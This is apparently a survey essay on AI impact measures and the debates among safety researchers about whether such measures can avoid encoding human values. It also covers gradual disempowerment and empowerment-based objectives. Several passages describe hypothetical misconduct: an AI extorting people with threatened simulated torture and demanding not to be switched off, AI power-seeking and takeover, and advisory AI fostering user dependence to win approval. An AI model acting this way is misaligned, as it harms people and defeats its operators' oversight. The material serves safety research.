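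### Pain, a distant planet, a keepsake and a baby

The hallway example shows how little POWER responds to pain. A woman who can choose among ten rooms has a POWER of 10/11. Suppose someone first holds her in agony for ten minutes. If each step lasts a minute and the discount factor is 0.9999, the delay lowers her POWER by about 0.0004. Ten minutes of dreamless sleep would lower it by the same amount, because random reward functions give agony and sleep the same average score. If the rooms were ten different torture chambers, her POWER on entering the hallway would still be 10/11. Attainable utility preservation would penalise an AI for replacing ten gardens with ten torture chambers, but with random goals it would penalise the reverse just as heavily.

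Her utility function can give the pain any weight she likes, so her attainable utility may fall a long way. How long it stays low depends on what the function covers. If it covers only her future, her attainable utility recovers fully once the pain stops. If it covers her whole life, the ten minutes lower it permanently, even though she has forgotten them. Attainable utility theory works with both kinds of function and doesn't favour either.

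The same choice arises for suffering far away. The news from Iniron lowers the attainable utility of people who care about the victims, but doesn't reduce those people's power. Even the victims might lose little power if they were already in cells they could never leave, because the start of the torture would hardly change what they could do. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader imagined an alien planet that had vanished. If that planet had held only suffering, the reader would learn from news of it that the history of the universe was worse than they had thought, but they could still achieve everything they could before.

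When a keepsake such as a grandmother's vase breaks, its owner's attainable utility falls by however much she cared about it. Her measured power may also fall, because she has one fewer vase, but it would fall just as much if she lost a supermarket vase that held flowers equally well.

Some beings can suffer without having plans. A newborn baby can't choose between futures, so the best plan available to it is whatever happens. Its attainable utility is then its expected utility, which the formula can handle if someone other than the baby supplies a utility function that scores the baby's experiences. But because the baby has only one possible future, its POWER is 1/2 and its empowerment is 0 bits, whether that future is comfortable or agonising. Neither number will change unless the baby gains some control over events. An adult may lose power when a baby suffers, for instance by having to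 stay at home with it, which would give an AI a reason to avoid hurting the baby, but that reason leaves out the baby's suffering.

### An AI that threatens torture

In an online discussion with Turner, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, suggested that people might have a goal such as never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner conceded that AUP does nothing to stop an AI from simulating minds that suffer, partly because its formal models can't represent the AI's own reasoning as an effect on the world. He thought this was probably a separate problem. Dai then asked about an AI that deliberately creates suffering to extort something from people.

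Suppose an AI needs a building permit and threatens to simulate a person in agony until an official signs it. The simulation might need one computer for an hour, or none if the official signs at once. Dai worried that, for some goals, extortion could be the plan with the lowest measured impact, because creating extreme suffering may require very little physical change.

Turner gave two main replies. The first was that AUP limits how hard an AI pursues its goal, because gaining power incurs a penalty. The second was that AUP accounts for how the operators would respond, because the AI simulates a long period of inaction after each action it considers. If the operators would learn of the threat and switch the AI off, it would become much less able to achieve almost every auxiliary goal, so the penalty would be large. The AI would have to be extremely sure of keeping the threat secret, which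 is difficult when it is threatening its operators.

Dai answered that the AI might threaten other people and demand, among other things, that they keep quiet about it. Or it might threaten the operators and demand that they leave it switched on. Turner thought the threat against the operators wouldn't be credible. AUP evaluates the threat as though it were the AI's last action, so in that calculation the AI never carries it out and the operators are free to switch the AI off. Turner said only that the threat against outsiders would depend on what the AI was trying to get, and was broadly sceptical that an AUP agent would choose anything so offensive.

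These replies give an AI reasons to avoid extortion, but the suffering torture causes is not one of them. The penalty depends on how the operators would react. It would be equally large if they switched the AI off over a harmless formatting error, and almost zero if they never found out about the extortion. An AI might also make its threat credible by building a device that would start the torture automatically, without further action from the AI. Building the device could incur a separate penalty, but its size would depend on how the device affected the AI's abilities, not on the device's purpose.

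Turner doubted that preventing temporary harms was the main purpose of an impact measure. On this view, a measure succeeds if people can recover from the bad things an AI does. Dai found this puzzling, because people usually describe impact measures as a way of avoiding harmful side effects, and a temporary harm is still a side effect. The word "recover" also fits the tortured person poorly. She may be able to do everything she could do before, but she will still have suffered for ten minutes.

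They also disagreed about whether people really want such suffering never to happen. Turner argued that if they did, that goal would have failed long ago. Dai replied that people might care about not being responsible for causing it, and that a superintelligent AI could probably cause far worse suffering than anything so far. TurnTrout (2020) returned to the point in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, arguing that it isn't realistic for one past event to partly ruin the whole universe for us forever. Martín Soto disagreed in the comments, citing the Holocaust. Soto argued that people can keep working for a better future while still counting a past horror as a loss, perhaps one so large that it would be hard for later good to outweigh it.

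Soto's objection applies even to goals that no single event could destroy. TurnTrout's own essay describes much of what people care about as roughly additive over time and space, so that something bad in one place doesn't stop them from making things better in another. If values add up this way, a terrible event can greatly reduce the total while leaving people just as able to add to it, and a measure of power would miss that harm.

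### One human, some pigeons or some cats

Impact measures also have to compare harms to different beings. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) discusses a self-driving car that will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. Armstrong commented that the car needs more "semantic structure", meaning information about what the things around it are. A pedestrian dying is bad, while a pigeon flying off the road is fine.

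Vika replied that the example didn't show this. Relative reachability and attainable utility can both distinguish hitting the pedestrian from startling the pigeon without a definition of a pedestrian, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options.

Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, then proposed a harder choice. A vehicle must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite ideas about how much these lives are worth, and Holtman doubted that anyone could reproduce those ideas by adjusting a few constants in a formula for lost options.

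The simplest form of relative reachability does very badly here. If the states record only who is alive, killing one human makes half of the states unreachable and scores 0.5, the same as breaking one vase. Killing ten cats scores 0.999 and killing two pigeons scores 0.75, so the vehicle would drive over the human to spare two pigeons.

A defender can fairly object that this list of states is crude. A living human can build houses, write letters and repair vehicles, so a more detailed list would connect her survival to far more possible futures than a pigeon's and probably put her first. But it would rank her by what she can bring about, which isn't how most people value lives. A sheepdog that manages a hillside of sheep may keep more futures open than a hospice patient who can no longer move, and a surgeon keeps open more than either. For the cats and pigeons, the exchange rate would depend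 on how many mice the cats catch, or on what else the animals affect, and would have little to do with how much they suffer or how fond people are of them.

Vika then clarified that she thought impact measures would probably need some semantic structure, though she would like to use as little as possible. An AI might learn much of it without explicit instruction, by observing how people have arranged the world. People put up fences to keep cats off motorways, for example, which is evidence that they want the cats to live. The AI could then give extra weight to states in which the cats or pigeons are alive.

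This would spare designers from assigning a value to each animal. It wouldn't make the measure neutral, because the fences are informative only as evidence of what people want. Holtman made a similar point about a measure that counts an impact as bad whenever the owner presses a dislike button. The button sends a single bit, so the formula seems to assume almost nothing, but that bit can depend on anything the owner believes or values.

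### A safeguard against catastrophe

Turner replied to Holtman that impact measures have two purposes, to stop an advanced AI from catastrophically seizing power and to discourage side effects such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. Turner expected that a clean solution to the first problem, if one exists, would need no semantic structure. Turner thought designers could also make a lot of progress on side effects without explicit semantic structure, but that discouraging side effects in a superhuman AI was hopeless unless they had also stopped it from seizing power.

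A neutral measure is easiest to defend as a safeguard against catastrophe, since people can lock a nuclear weapon without deciding which of two cities is more beautiful. TurnTrout supports this defence by conjecturing that the best plans for AIs whose goals conflict with ours tend to be catastrophic because gaining power would help the AIs achieve those goals. The argument is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future, and that, realistically, an AI has a reason to take that control away only if it wants the power for its own purposes. If so, a penalty on gaining power would prevent most catastrophes without any account of what people value.

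The first step depends on people's prospects being robust. Humans with energy, time and competence can usually find something worth doing, whereas an agent that cares only about universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoelace can lose everything in a second. Turner also considers an event that traumatises every human so badly that they can't get what they want, but leaves trout and AIs unharmed. This would reduce humans' power, even though the harm looks specific to them, because they would also be worse at building red cubes or staying alive.

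This reply covers much real suffering, since torture often leaves people unable to work or sleep. Sotala went further, suggesting that some human values may be closely tied to keeping options open. Boredom, for instance, might exist because repeating one experience forever leaves a person unprepared for danger. Turner agreed that evolution probably selected some values for such reasons. But a value can outlast its original purpose. Even if pain exists because injuries make animals less capable, people still mind pain that comes without an injury.

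The defence therefore does not cover the brief torture, the keepsake or the choice between cats and pigeons. Turner conceded to Holtman that a full treatment of side effects would need semantic structure, both for harms that depend on people's values and for harms too far away to affect the AI's options. An AI could break a vase on the other side of the planet without changing how well it could pursue its auxiliary goals.

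A penalty on power would also miss some catastrophes. Turner makes an exception for "evil" goals, which value harming people for its own sake, and mentions an AI that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Joe Collman, a commenter, pointed out a gap in the conjecture's wording. People teleported to the moon tend to die because they have no oxygen, but giving them oxygen wouldn't keep them alive for long. Similarly, power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe, and an AI that never sought power might still cause one in some other way. To show that a penalty on power is enough, the conjecture has to mean that there would be no catastrophe without power-seeking, at least for goals that aren't evil. Turner gives informal reasons to believe this but no proof.

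Another commenter, Andrew Jacob Sauer, objected that "catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different severity. An asteroid that killed everyone would at least end torture, whereas an AI with the exact opposite of human values might torture people indefinitely. If such an AI were about to escape, Sauer would rather release one that only wanted to make paperclips, even though this would make a catastrophe almost certain. Turner agreed, and said "catastrophe" was never supposed to mean the worst possible outcome. POWER can't be used to represent the preference they share, because death and endless torture each leave a person with a single future and a score of 1/2.

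## A yellow light, a bucket of water and AlphaGo: the case that values are needed

Turner expected a safeguard against catastrophe to work without semantic structure, but Armstrong had already argued in 2019 that any useful definition of low impact needs some information about human preferences. This was partly self-criticism, because the penalties Armstrong developed with Levinstein were also meant to keep the rest of the world the same while an AI changed one small thing.

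### Four outputs, one of them a war

Armstrong imagines a laboratory announcing that it has built a low-impact AI. The AI only answers questions and has four possible outputs. Three switch on a green, a red or a blue light. The researchers can't remember whether the fourth switches on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war.

Almost anyone would say that starting a nuclear war has a far higher impact than switching on a yellow light. But some utility functions reverse this ranking. Suppose one gives 100 points if no yellow light shines in the room during the hour, and subtracts an astronomically large number of points if one does. By this function, the light has a huge impact and a nuclear war has little. An AI required to have a low impact by every possible utility function could therefore neither start the war nor switch on the light.

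Armstrong expects readers to reply that this is a very stupid utility function, and agrees. But ruling it out requires a standard for telling reasonable functions from unreasonable ones. Strangeness isn't enough, because some of the troublesome functions are close to ordinary morality. One of them might include everything that a kind person values but discount the future very steeply. Under that function, any delay in ending the world's suffering would be intolerable, so an AI that worked slowly and carefully would count as doing terrible damage.

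The same problem arises for definitions based on irreversibility. The second law of thermodynamics makes every action irreversible, and the consequences spread across the universe at the speed of light. To say that an AI has left the world nearly as it was, someone has to decide which features of the world matter and how much change in them counts as small. A penalty that protects a vase but ignores the convection currents in the air around it depends on such a decision. The designer may have made it without noticing, since people who build simulated rooms usually leave out the air, and the penalty may then go wrong in a room that has air.

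Shah asked whether Armstrong wanted less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on the first attempt. If so, Shah agreed, designers would have to define the right set of utility functions, which would be much harder than the rest of the problem. But Shah compared the yellow light to a no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no method can succeed in every possible case. People who work on programming languages constantly run into such theorems but still get decent results in most cases. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop, yet software tools catch many endless loops in the code people actually write. Similarly, a capable AI would probably come to describe the world in natural terms, and a goal about a single yellow light wouldn't look reasonable in those terms. Designers could be justifiably confident of this without a formal definition.

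Shah was mainly defending corrigibility, which Armstrong had criticised on the same grounds, and shared much of Armstrong's worry about impact measures. A definition also isn't necessarily neutral just because nobody has to write it down. An AI that learns which goals are reasonable from human books and behaviour has learned something about humans. The definition would be neutral only if any capable mind, including a Pebblehoarder's, would arrive at the same natural terms. That is plausible for the war, which would ruin the plans of almost any agent on Earth, but much less plausible for things that matter to one person.

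Turner thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly, because avoiding a huge change in utility is different from avoiding a huge change in attainable utility. An AI that avoids huge changes in utility can never switch on the yellow light, whereas one that avoids huge changes in attainable utility only has to make sure that someone who took over from it could still do well at each goal from then on. In Turner's example, someone who does a great many jumping jacks and then cripples herself has lost the ability to do them, and the ones she did earlier don't make up for that loss.

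Past losses stop counting in the same way. Suppose the yellow light comes on for a minute and the switch still works. A newcomer who hates yellow light can turn it off and have an hour without it, so the newcomer's prospects have hardly changed. The war might suit this newcomer, but it would ruin the prospects of newcomers with almost any other goal. So if an AI adds up the changes over many goals, each scored on the same scale, the war will score far worse than the light.

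This is a good answer to the yellow light, although somebody still has to choose the scale and the goals. One of Turner's critics showed how much that choice matters. Suppose an AI is playing Go online against a friend of its owner. It irreversibly replaces the friend with a simple Go program but keeps the friend's name on the screen. The AI can no longer win a game against the friend, but if its goal is defined only by the positions that appear on the screen from now on, it can achieve that goal as well as before, and the penalty is zero. Turner replied that this goal didn't depend on who the opponent was, and that the swap would be penalized under a goal that did. That is true, but someone has to know that the opponent's identity matters before adding such a goal to the list.

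### A bucket beside a pool

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, gave a more ordinary example. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in its way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. The robot's fastest route is straight ahead, kicking the bucket into the pool. Whether anyone can undo the kick depends on what people care about.

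| What the bucket holds | What people care about | Undoing the kick |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | Roughly how much there is | Dip the bucket back into the pool |
| Water prepared for an industrial process | The exact balance of salts | Possible, but slow and difficult |
| The last bath water of a woman's late husband | This particular water | Impossible |

Turner said that an AI trained with attainable utility preservation would walk round the bucket if it looked far enough ahead, because kicking it would change its ability to achieve most goals. He also said there was no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. Armstrong accepted this in the pool example but not as a general policy, because any action causes a huge and irreparable loss by some utility function, and an AI that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be willing to kick the bucket when nobody cares about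 the contents and there is something to gain by kicking it. Whether the kick is forbidden, allowed or required therefore depends on what people want.

Turner answered that the example rested on a mistaken idea of what an impact measure is for. Working out how to affect people as little as possible is really hard, and Turner said that AUP doesn't try to do it. AUP aims to keep the AI from taking people's power away, so that they can still get it to do what they want. A robot that wastes a minute walking round an ordinary bucket is annoying, but its owner can correct it.

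The same owner could also correct a robot that had kicked over the bath water, but the correction would only affect what it did next time. Krakovna thought the discussion of salts and molecules distracted people from this point. In her summary, a value-agnostic measure can't distinguish precious water from water that doesn't matter, so it may give the same penalty for kicking either bucket. If AUP uses information about human preferences to choose its goals, it can distinguish the buckets, but that would be consistent with Armstrong's claim that values are needed. Armstrong called the summary excellent. Turner also found it cogent, but thought there was a deeper disagreement about what people need an impact measure to do.

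Two other commenters tried to separate the buckets without using preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that the difference in how hard their contents are to replace would largely separate them. For most goals that use the water, losing it sets the agent back by about the effort needed to replace it. Suppose ordinary water takes a minute to replace and the industrial mixture takes a day. If AUP works as people intuitively expect, which Cohen was very unsure about, it will give a much larger penalty for spilling the mixture. The mixture is also useful for more goals, which raises the penalty further.

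This puts the first two rows of the table in the right order using only facts about chemistry and industry. But it depends on the assumption that most goals don't distinguish one collection of atoms from another, which makes the bath water as easy to replace as the water in the first row. The widow would disagree, for reasons that can't be learned from the cost of bath water.

Donald Hobson proposed looking at later effects, with the rule that an AI should never knowingly affect large amounts of energy. Suppose there are two identical buckets of water. Somebody will soon tip the first into the pool anyway, while the second will supply a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts aren't quite right. An AI can predict an explosion in the second case but not in the first. Under Hobson's rule, the AI could shuffle a pack of cards that was already well shuffled, even if the new order would turn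 out to have some huge effect that it couldn't foresee. But if it worked out exactly how to twitch its elbow to cause a hurricane, it would not be allowed to make that movement.

Hobson correctly insisted that this rule makes no reference to human judgement. It would rule out many disasters, including the exploding reactor, but it would also stop an AI from switching on a power station for people who wanted electricity, and it would do little to prevent a cup of poisoned tea. Armstrong replied that what people count as the same thing varies too much for a physical measure to capture. For example, purple-tinted alcohol is an acceptable substitute for the water if people just need a liquid, but nothing can replace the water if it is a memento.

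### How much an AI would need to know

Krakovna still saw some hope for impact measures. If there is a fire on the other side of the pool, a low penalty weight lets the robot run through the bucket. If the water is precious, putting extra weight on the states or goals that involve it can protect it. Neither adjustment requires a complete account of what people value.

In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion that Turner started in 2019, Krakovna proposed replacing neutrality with the standard that designing an impact measure should be easier than learning human values in general. She thought an algorithm called RLSP might already meet it. Without instructions from anyone, RLSP infers what people care about from the state of the world it finds, much as an AI might learn from fences beside a motorway that people want cats to live.

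Using this method, a robot could infer that someone wants to keep a bucket of old bath water if it has stood untouched beside a pool for a year while people have moved everything else. But a forgotten bucket might look exactly the same. The robot could ask, if anyone who knew the answer was nearby.

Armstrong said that he and Krakovna fully agreed. He had always claimed that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them. People disagree deeply about morality but much less about what a low-impact AI should do. Armstrong thought people of every political, moral and cultural persuasion would accept the advice not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about convection currents. The set of reasonable utility functions is therefore easier to define than a utility function that gets morality right.

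The widow's bath water fits this concession well. Almost everyone would agree that the robot should leave the water alone once they knew whose it was, so nobody has to resolve a moral dispute. The robot lacks a fact about one woman's attachment, which is uncontroversial but too specific to appear in any general list of reasonable goals.

Filan was less sure that so little information would be enough. Any computer that does something important disturbs the weather and changes when people do things, so they meet different partners and have different children. An impact measure that excluded these effects but still included the ones that matter would need a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge how good it is. Filan suspected that providing this description would take about as much human input as teaching an AI values, and that designers could then use the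 values directly instead of measuring impact. He described this as an impression rather than a belief, and said he couldn't quite convince himself that no good method existed.

Another participant in the discussion still saw a possible use for the work. Designers usually ask people which of two scenarios is better. They could instead ask how different the scenarios are, and in what respects, and train the AI's model of the world on the answers. Two people who disagree about whether a new motorway is good might agree that it is a bigger change than a new bus stop. The participant doubted that this would remove the main obstacles to teaching an AI values, but thought it might make them clearer.

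Armstrong and Krakovna seem to have the stronger argument about how much an AI needs to know about human values, at least in ordinary cases. A robot can learn that people care about vases and not air currents without learning what they think about euthanasia. But by agreeing that an AI needs some of this knowledge, they give up strict neutrality. If an AI were mistaken about what people care about, its impact measure would be mistaken too, and researchers had hoped to keep the two from failing together.

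### Objective, safe and useful

Shah generalized the dilemma. An impact measure should be objective (independent of human values), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) and useful (leaving the AI able to do worthwhile things). Shah thinks it is hard to satisfy all three at once, and that researchers had concentrated on the first two while saying little about usefulness.

An impact measure can easily be objective and safe if it doesn't have to be useful. Suppose an AI can earn at most 1 point for its task and gets 0 for doing nothing. Shah's example is a 2-point penalty for doing anything else. The AI can then score at most 1 − 2 = −1 by acting, so it will do nothing. The penalty contains no human values and prevents every catastrophe the AI might cause by acting. It met most of Turner's proposed criteria for a good impact measure, but not the requirement that the measure express a natural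 concept.

To show how objectivity conflicts with the other demands, Shah used the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best human players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games extremely highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, and an impact measure should have ruled it out. People don't value it that highly, so a useful measure should allow AlphaGo. The board, the moves and the computer are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how a measure with no information about values could rule AlphaGo out in one case and allow it in the other.

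Turner replied that an AI could beat people at Go while leaving them able to beat it, for instance by switching it off and playing on without it. A single defeat would be a catastrophe if the goal were to preserve humanity's unbroken record, but Turner thought human goals aren't like that. Real catastrophes, unlike losing at Go, make people less able to achieve many different goals. This reply led Dai to ask about extreme suffering.

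Turner also observed that the example wasn't value-agnostic, and that AlphaGo arguably has a minuscule objective impact. Shah answered that this was the point, because if people had cared enough about Go, something with a minuscule objective impact would have been catastrophic. So either impact depends on values, or an impact measure fails to prevent some catastrophes, or it stops the AI from doing anything useful.

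Shah's argument is logically sound, because for any measure that ignores values, one can describe people who would be horrified by something it permits. But nobody is building AI for those people, and a designer might reasonably accept a measure that fails only for them. Turner's reply therefore has some force, since the goals that humans actually have are mostly robust. The reply still depends on a claim about what humans care about, namely that a single defeat wouldn't ruin everything for us, so a designer who relies on it has considered human values before deciding to leave them out of the measure.

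Shah considered the argument that the three demands conflict strong enough that anyone proposing an impact measure should explain why it doesn't apply, but didn't claim it was a proof. Turner warned against concluding too quickly that something is impossible, pointing out that one person had developed AUP in two months and that it had already solved several problems that had looked impossible. Turner later stopped using his own long list of criteria but said that Shah's three were about right.

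Shah suggested a test case closer to what people want from AI than a board game is, in which someone asks an AI to design a robot that cares for the elderly. He tentatively claimed that AUP would either prevent the AI from doing this well or permit some plan that ends in catastrophe. For example, the design might contain ideas that help other people build a dangerous AI. An impact measure strict enough to block every such chain of events would probably block the care robot too. A looser one would have to distinguish good uses of a design from bad ones.

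### Values by way of the off switch

Turner had another answer, which doesn't depend on what people value. AUP penalises any action, such as extortion, that would make the operators more likely to switch the AI off, so the operators' approval can bring values in indirectly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can score 100 on an auxiliary goal if it stays on and 0 if it is switched off. If it does nothing, there is a 1% chance that the operators will switch it off, so its expected score is 99. A plan that would appal them raises that chance to 60% and lowers the expected score to 40. The penalty before scaling is the difference, 59, even though the auxiliary goal has nothing to do with what the operators like.

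This approach handles the AlphaGo case. In a world where people couldn't bear to lose at Go, the operators would switch off a program that was about to beat a champion, so the penalty would be large. In our world they would let it play, so the penalty would be small. The same formula gives both results without anyone having to specify how people feel about Go.

Shah was pleased by this but not satisfied. If an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth, people would badly want the AI to deflect it, and the AI might know that. But deflecting it would leave the AI far more able to achieve its auxiliary goals than doing nothing would, so AUP would still penalise the rescue. Approval also protects only what people would find out about. If the widow is away for a month and nobody else knows about the bucket, the robot has no reason to expect anyone to switch it off during that time.

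Shah added that the more AUP relies on approval, the less value-agnostic it is. Turner himself had warned against basing an impact measure substantially on learned values. He replied that AUP needs no input from value learning. The formula doesn't, but to calculate the penalty correctly, the AI has to predict what its operators will object to, and it can hardly do that without a good idea of what they value. If it underestimates how upset people would be, it will also underestimate the penalty.

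### Choosing two

In another discussion, Turner tentatively suggested that designers might have to choose two of three things: large effects, no specified ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. An ontology is a ready-made account of what the world contains, such as people, vases and buildings. Turner could see how an AI might have small good effects without an ontology or assumptions about values, as with AUP. An AI given an ontology might have large good effects and avoid catastrophes without assuming much about what people prefer. If the rule is right, a designer who wants large effects without an ontology will have to assume a good deal about values.

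The person Turner was talking to would have been surprised if the second combination worked, and gave the example of a self-driving car. A crash is tragic, but a trainer might regard it as an acceptable kind of failure, whereas deliberately covering it up is unacceptable. It is hard to see how an AI could consistently tell these failures apart without inferring what people value.

Turner answered that people should be more careful before saying that something requires information about values, because one definition may seem to require it while another framing of the problem does not. An AI that only does small things shouldn't need a complete specification of human values, even though it is tempting to describe "small" by listing everything people wouldn't like.

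Turner's rule is compatible with much of what Shah said. Both expect leaving values out to have a drawback, which in Turner's version is a limit on how much good an AI can do. It is unclear, though, how neutral an ontology can be. Krakovna's example of the green and blue vases showed that deciding which differences to include in a description takes some knowledge of what people care about. An ontology that lists "vase" but omits "convection current" contains Armstrong's advice in another form.

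Small good effects may also be less valuable than they sound. One participant in the discussion of pessimism thought AUP aimed to avoid only catastrophic side effects. If so, an AI that was safe only because of AUP would be a poor choice for inventing a better widget or helping someone with her career, since it might still do a lot of lesser damage. People would have to reserve it for work that reduced the risk of global catastrophe, where such damage might be worth accepting.

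### Drifting off the rails

During the argument about AlphaGo, Turner asked for an example of a terrible scenario with low objective impact and said nobody had yet produced one. Christiano answered with a scenario in which no AI does anything that looks like a disaster.

Christiano thinks people will want AI to help them through a difficult period, perhaps by enforcing agreements about dangerous technology, building better AI and improving institutions. He thinks the most likely terrible outcome is that AI makes the world change faster and faster, until people understand little of what is happening, can't achieve anything without AI and can no longer choose their future. They might see that they ought to slow down, but they wouldn't trust everyone else to do the same. This could happen over a few months or years. Christiano asked in what sense this outcome has more objective impact than the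 uses people intended.

The question is difficult because the good and bad versions both transform the world. An AI that helps a government negotiate a treaty, reform its tax system and rebuild its health service has a huge impact if it does the job well. A penalty strict enough to prevent the drift would prevent this too. Christiano thought low impact would be useful in a different situation, where people could build an AI that would quickly transform the world but had all decided not to, and were mainly afraid of doing it by accident. That situation is coherent, but he considered it quite unlikely.

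Turner replied that a good measure would limit how far each AI could push the world in any direction, and would prevent surprises about what an AI could do. Ideally, many such AIs together would never have more impact than the sum of their separate limits. This might slow things down, and low-impact AIs that answer technical questions might also help researchers solve the rest of the alignment problem.

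A limit on each AI helps against a single AI that seizes power, but many small limits can add up to a large one. If ten million AIs are each allowed to take over one ten-millionth of the decisions that people now make, together they are allowed to take over all of those decisions. Developers would also have to keep the limits while competing with each other. Turner listed this among the reasons for pessimism, noting that the first developer to set the limit too high, or to drop it, could undo everyone else's caution.

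The effect of one AI on one person can add up in the same way. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice and proves that a small influence at each step can still lead to a large total loss. Suppose someone earns 1 point per round and the discount factor is 0.99, so her prospects are worth 100. If bad advice adds a 1% chance in each round of trapping her for good in a state worth nothing, her prospects fall to about 50. An adviser can also make her more dependent by recommending what she was about to do anyway. A check on how much each message changes her behaviour would find no effect, although later messages would have more influence over her.

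Oberman's model also raises a problem for Turner's answer about approval. An adviser that earns its reward from approval in each round may do best by cultivating dependence, provided the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, this is the better strategy in a session of sixteen rounds but not in one of fifteen. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a related pattern in real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had above-average approval. Operators who rely on approval to detect a gradual loss of control may therefore miss it.

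*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the scenario so far. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Votes and boycotts give people some explicit control, but this dependence also protects them when they aren't trying to control anything. If AI does most of the work, that protection weakens. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a state that relied on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too.

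No AI has to seize power for this to happen. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, and governments adopt it because they fear other countries. When a business uses its new wealth to influence the law, the law becomes less able to restrain business. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from what people want even while every AI does what it was instructed to do. They cite Christiano's writing on a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as an earlier version of the idea.

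Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, but not feedback that would hold it back, such as protest movements and organised resistance to a technology. This is a reasonable objection to treating the scenario as a forecast. It answers Christiano less well, because people have to recognise a harmful change before they can organise against it, and a measure was supposed to help them do that.

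A defender of objective impact could say that gradual disempowerment is a clear example of it. People who can't influence the economy or the state are less able to achieve almost any goal, so a measure of human power would detect the loss even if no measure of a single AI did. Kulveit and colleagues use the term absolute disempowerment for cases in which people struggle to afford food or land because AIs outbid them. The argument works for those cases, because a hungry person is worse off whatever her goals are.

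It doesn't settle what they call relative disempowerment. In that case people may be richer than ever, perhaps living on a generous state income, while machines make most of the important decisions. They are better able to travel, study and look after their families, but less able to change how society works. Whether their power has risen or fallen overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. They leave open how to distinguish AI that usefully extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military systems alone.

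Sharma and colleagues use a person's own values to distinguish disempowerment from the loss of a skill. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation is not disempowered, because she can still get where she wants to go. She is disempowered if she starts to act against her values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that assessing permanent disempowerment involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A farmer who retires on a large state income but has no influence over the state may be more or less powerful than her grandmother, depending on those judgements.

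## Counting the goals that people can reach

Whether the retired farmer has more power than her grandmother depends on how much weight each ability gets. Heitzig and Potham propose giving every possible goal the same weight and counting, roughly, how many a person can reach. Their AI has no task of its own. It tries to keep the count high for everyone its actions affect, without ever forming a belief about what any of them wants. They published a first version, with an experiment, in August 2025. Their August 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formulas from axioms.

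Heitzig and Potham leave out people's actual goals because goals change, and because the same behaviour often fits several goals, so an AI that tried to learn them could easily be wrong. They measure people's abilities directly, whereas attainable utility preservation tracks the AI's abilities.

### From goals to bits

A goal here is a set of states that would satisfy someone, such as all the states in which a woman is at her sister's house. Her capability C of attaining a goal g is 1 if she has already attained it. If she hasn't, it depends on what is likely to happen next:

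C_g(s) = γ × E[C_g(next state)]

Here γ is the discount factor, so C is the discounted probability that she will reach the goal. Unlike POWER, the formula uses a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, including the mistakes she would make.

Her individual power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over g of C_g(s)^ζ

The number ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes goals that a person might fail to reach count for less. Suppose ζ is 2, delay doesn't matter, and the woman's three possible goals are being at home, where she is now, visiting her sister, and seeing the sea. If she is certain to manage whichever trip she chooses, her power is log₂(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.58 bits. If a bus strike cuts her chance of managing each trip to 50%, her power falls to log₂(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.58 bits. If ζ were 1, two goals with a 50% chance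 would together count as much as one certain goal, and her power would be 1 bit.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* shows that seven axioms lead to this formula. One requires that adding an unreachable goal to the list leaves a person's power unchanged. Another requires that power rises when probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which is why ζ must exceed 1. The axioms don't fix its value, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly for symmetry. If a person fully controls an event with ten possible outcomes, she has log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of power. If chance alone decides and each outcome is equally likely, a ζ of 2 gives her log₂(10 × 0.1²), or −3.32, bits.

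The neutrality axiom matters most here. It requires that the power measure I depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. If an AI replaces the woman's chance of seeing her sister with an equal chance of seeing a lawnmower museum, her power stays the same.

### Three terrible options

Economists had already found that neutral assumptions about freedom lead to counting. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible axioms force us to rank sets of options by the number of options they contain. The axioms are:

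- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

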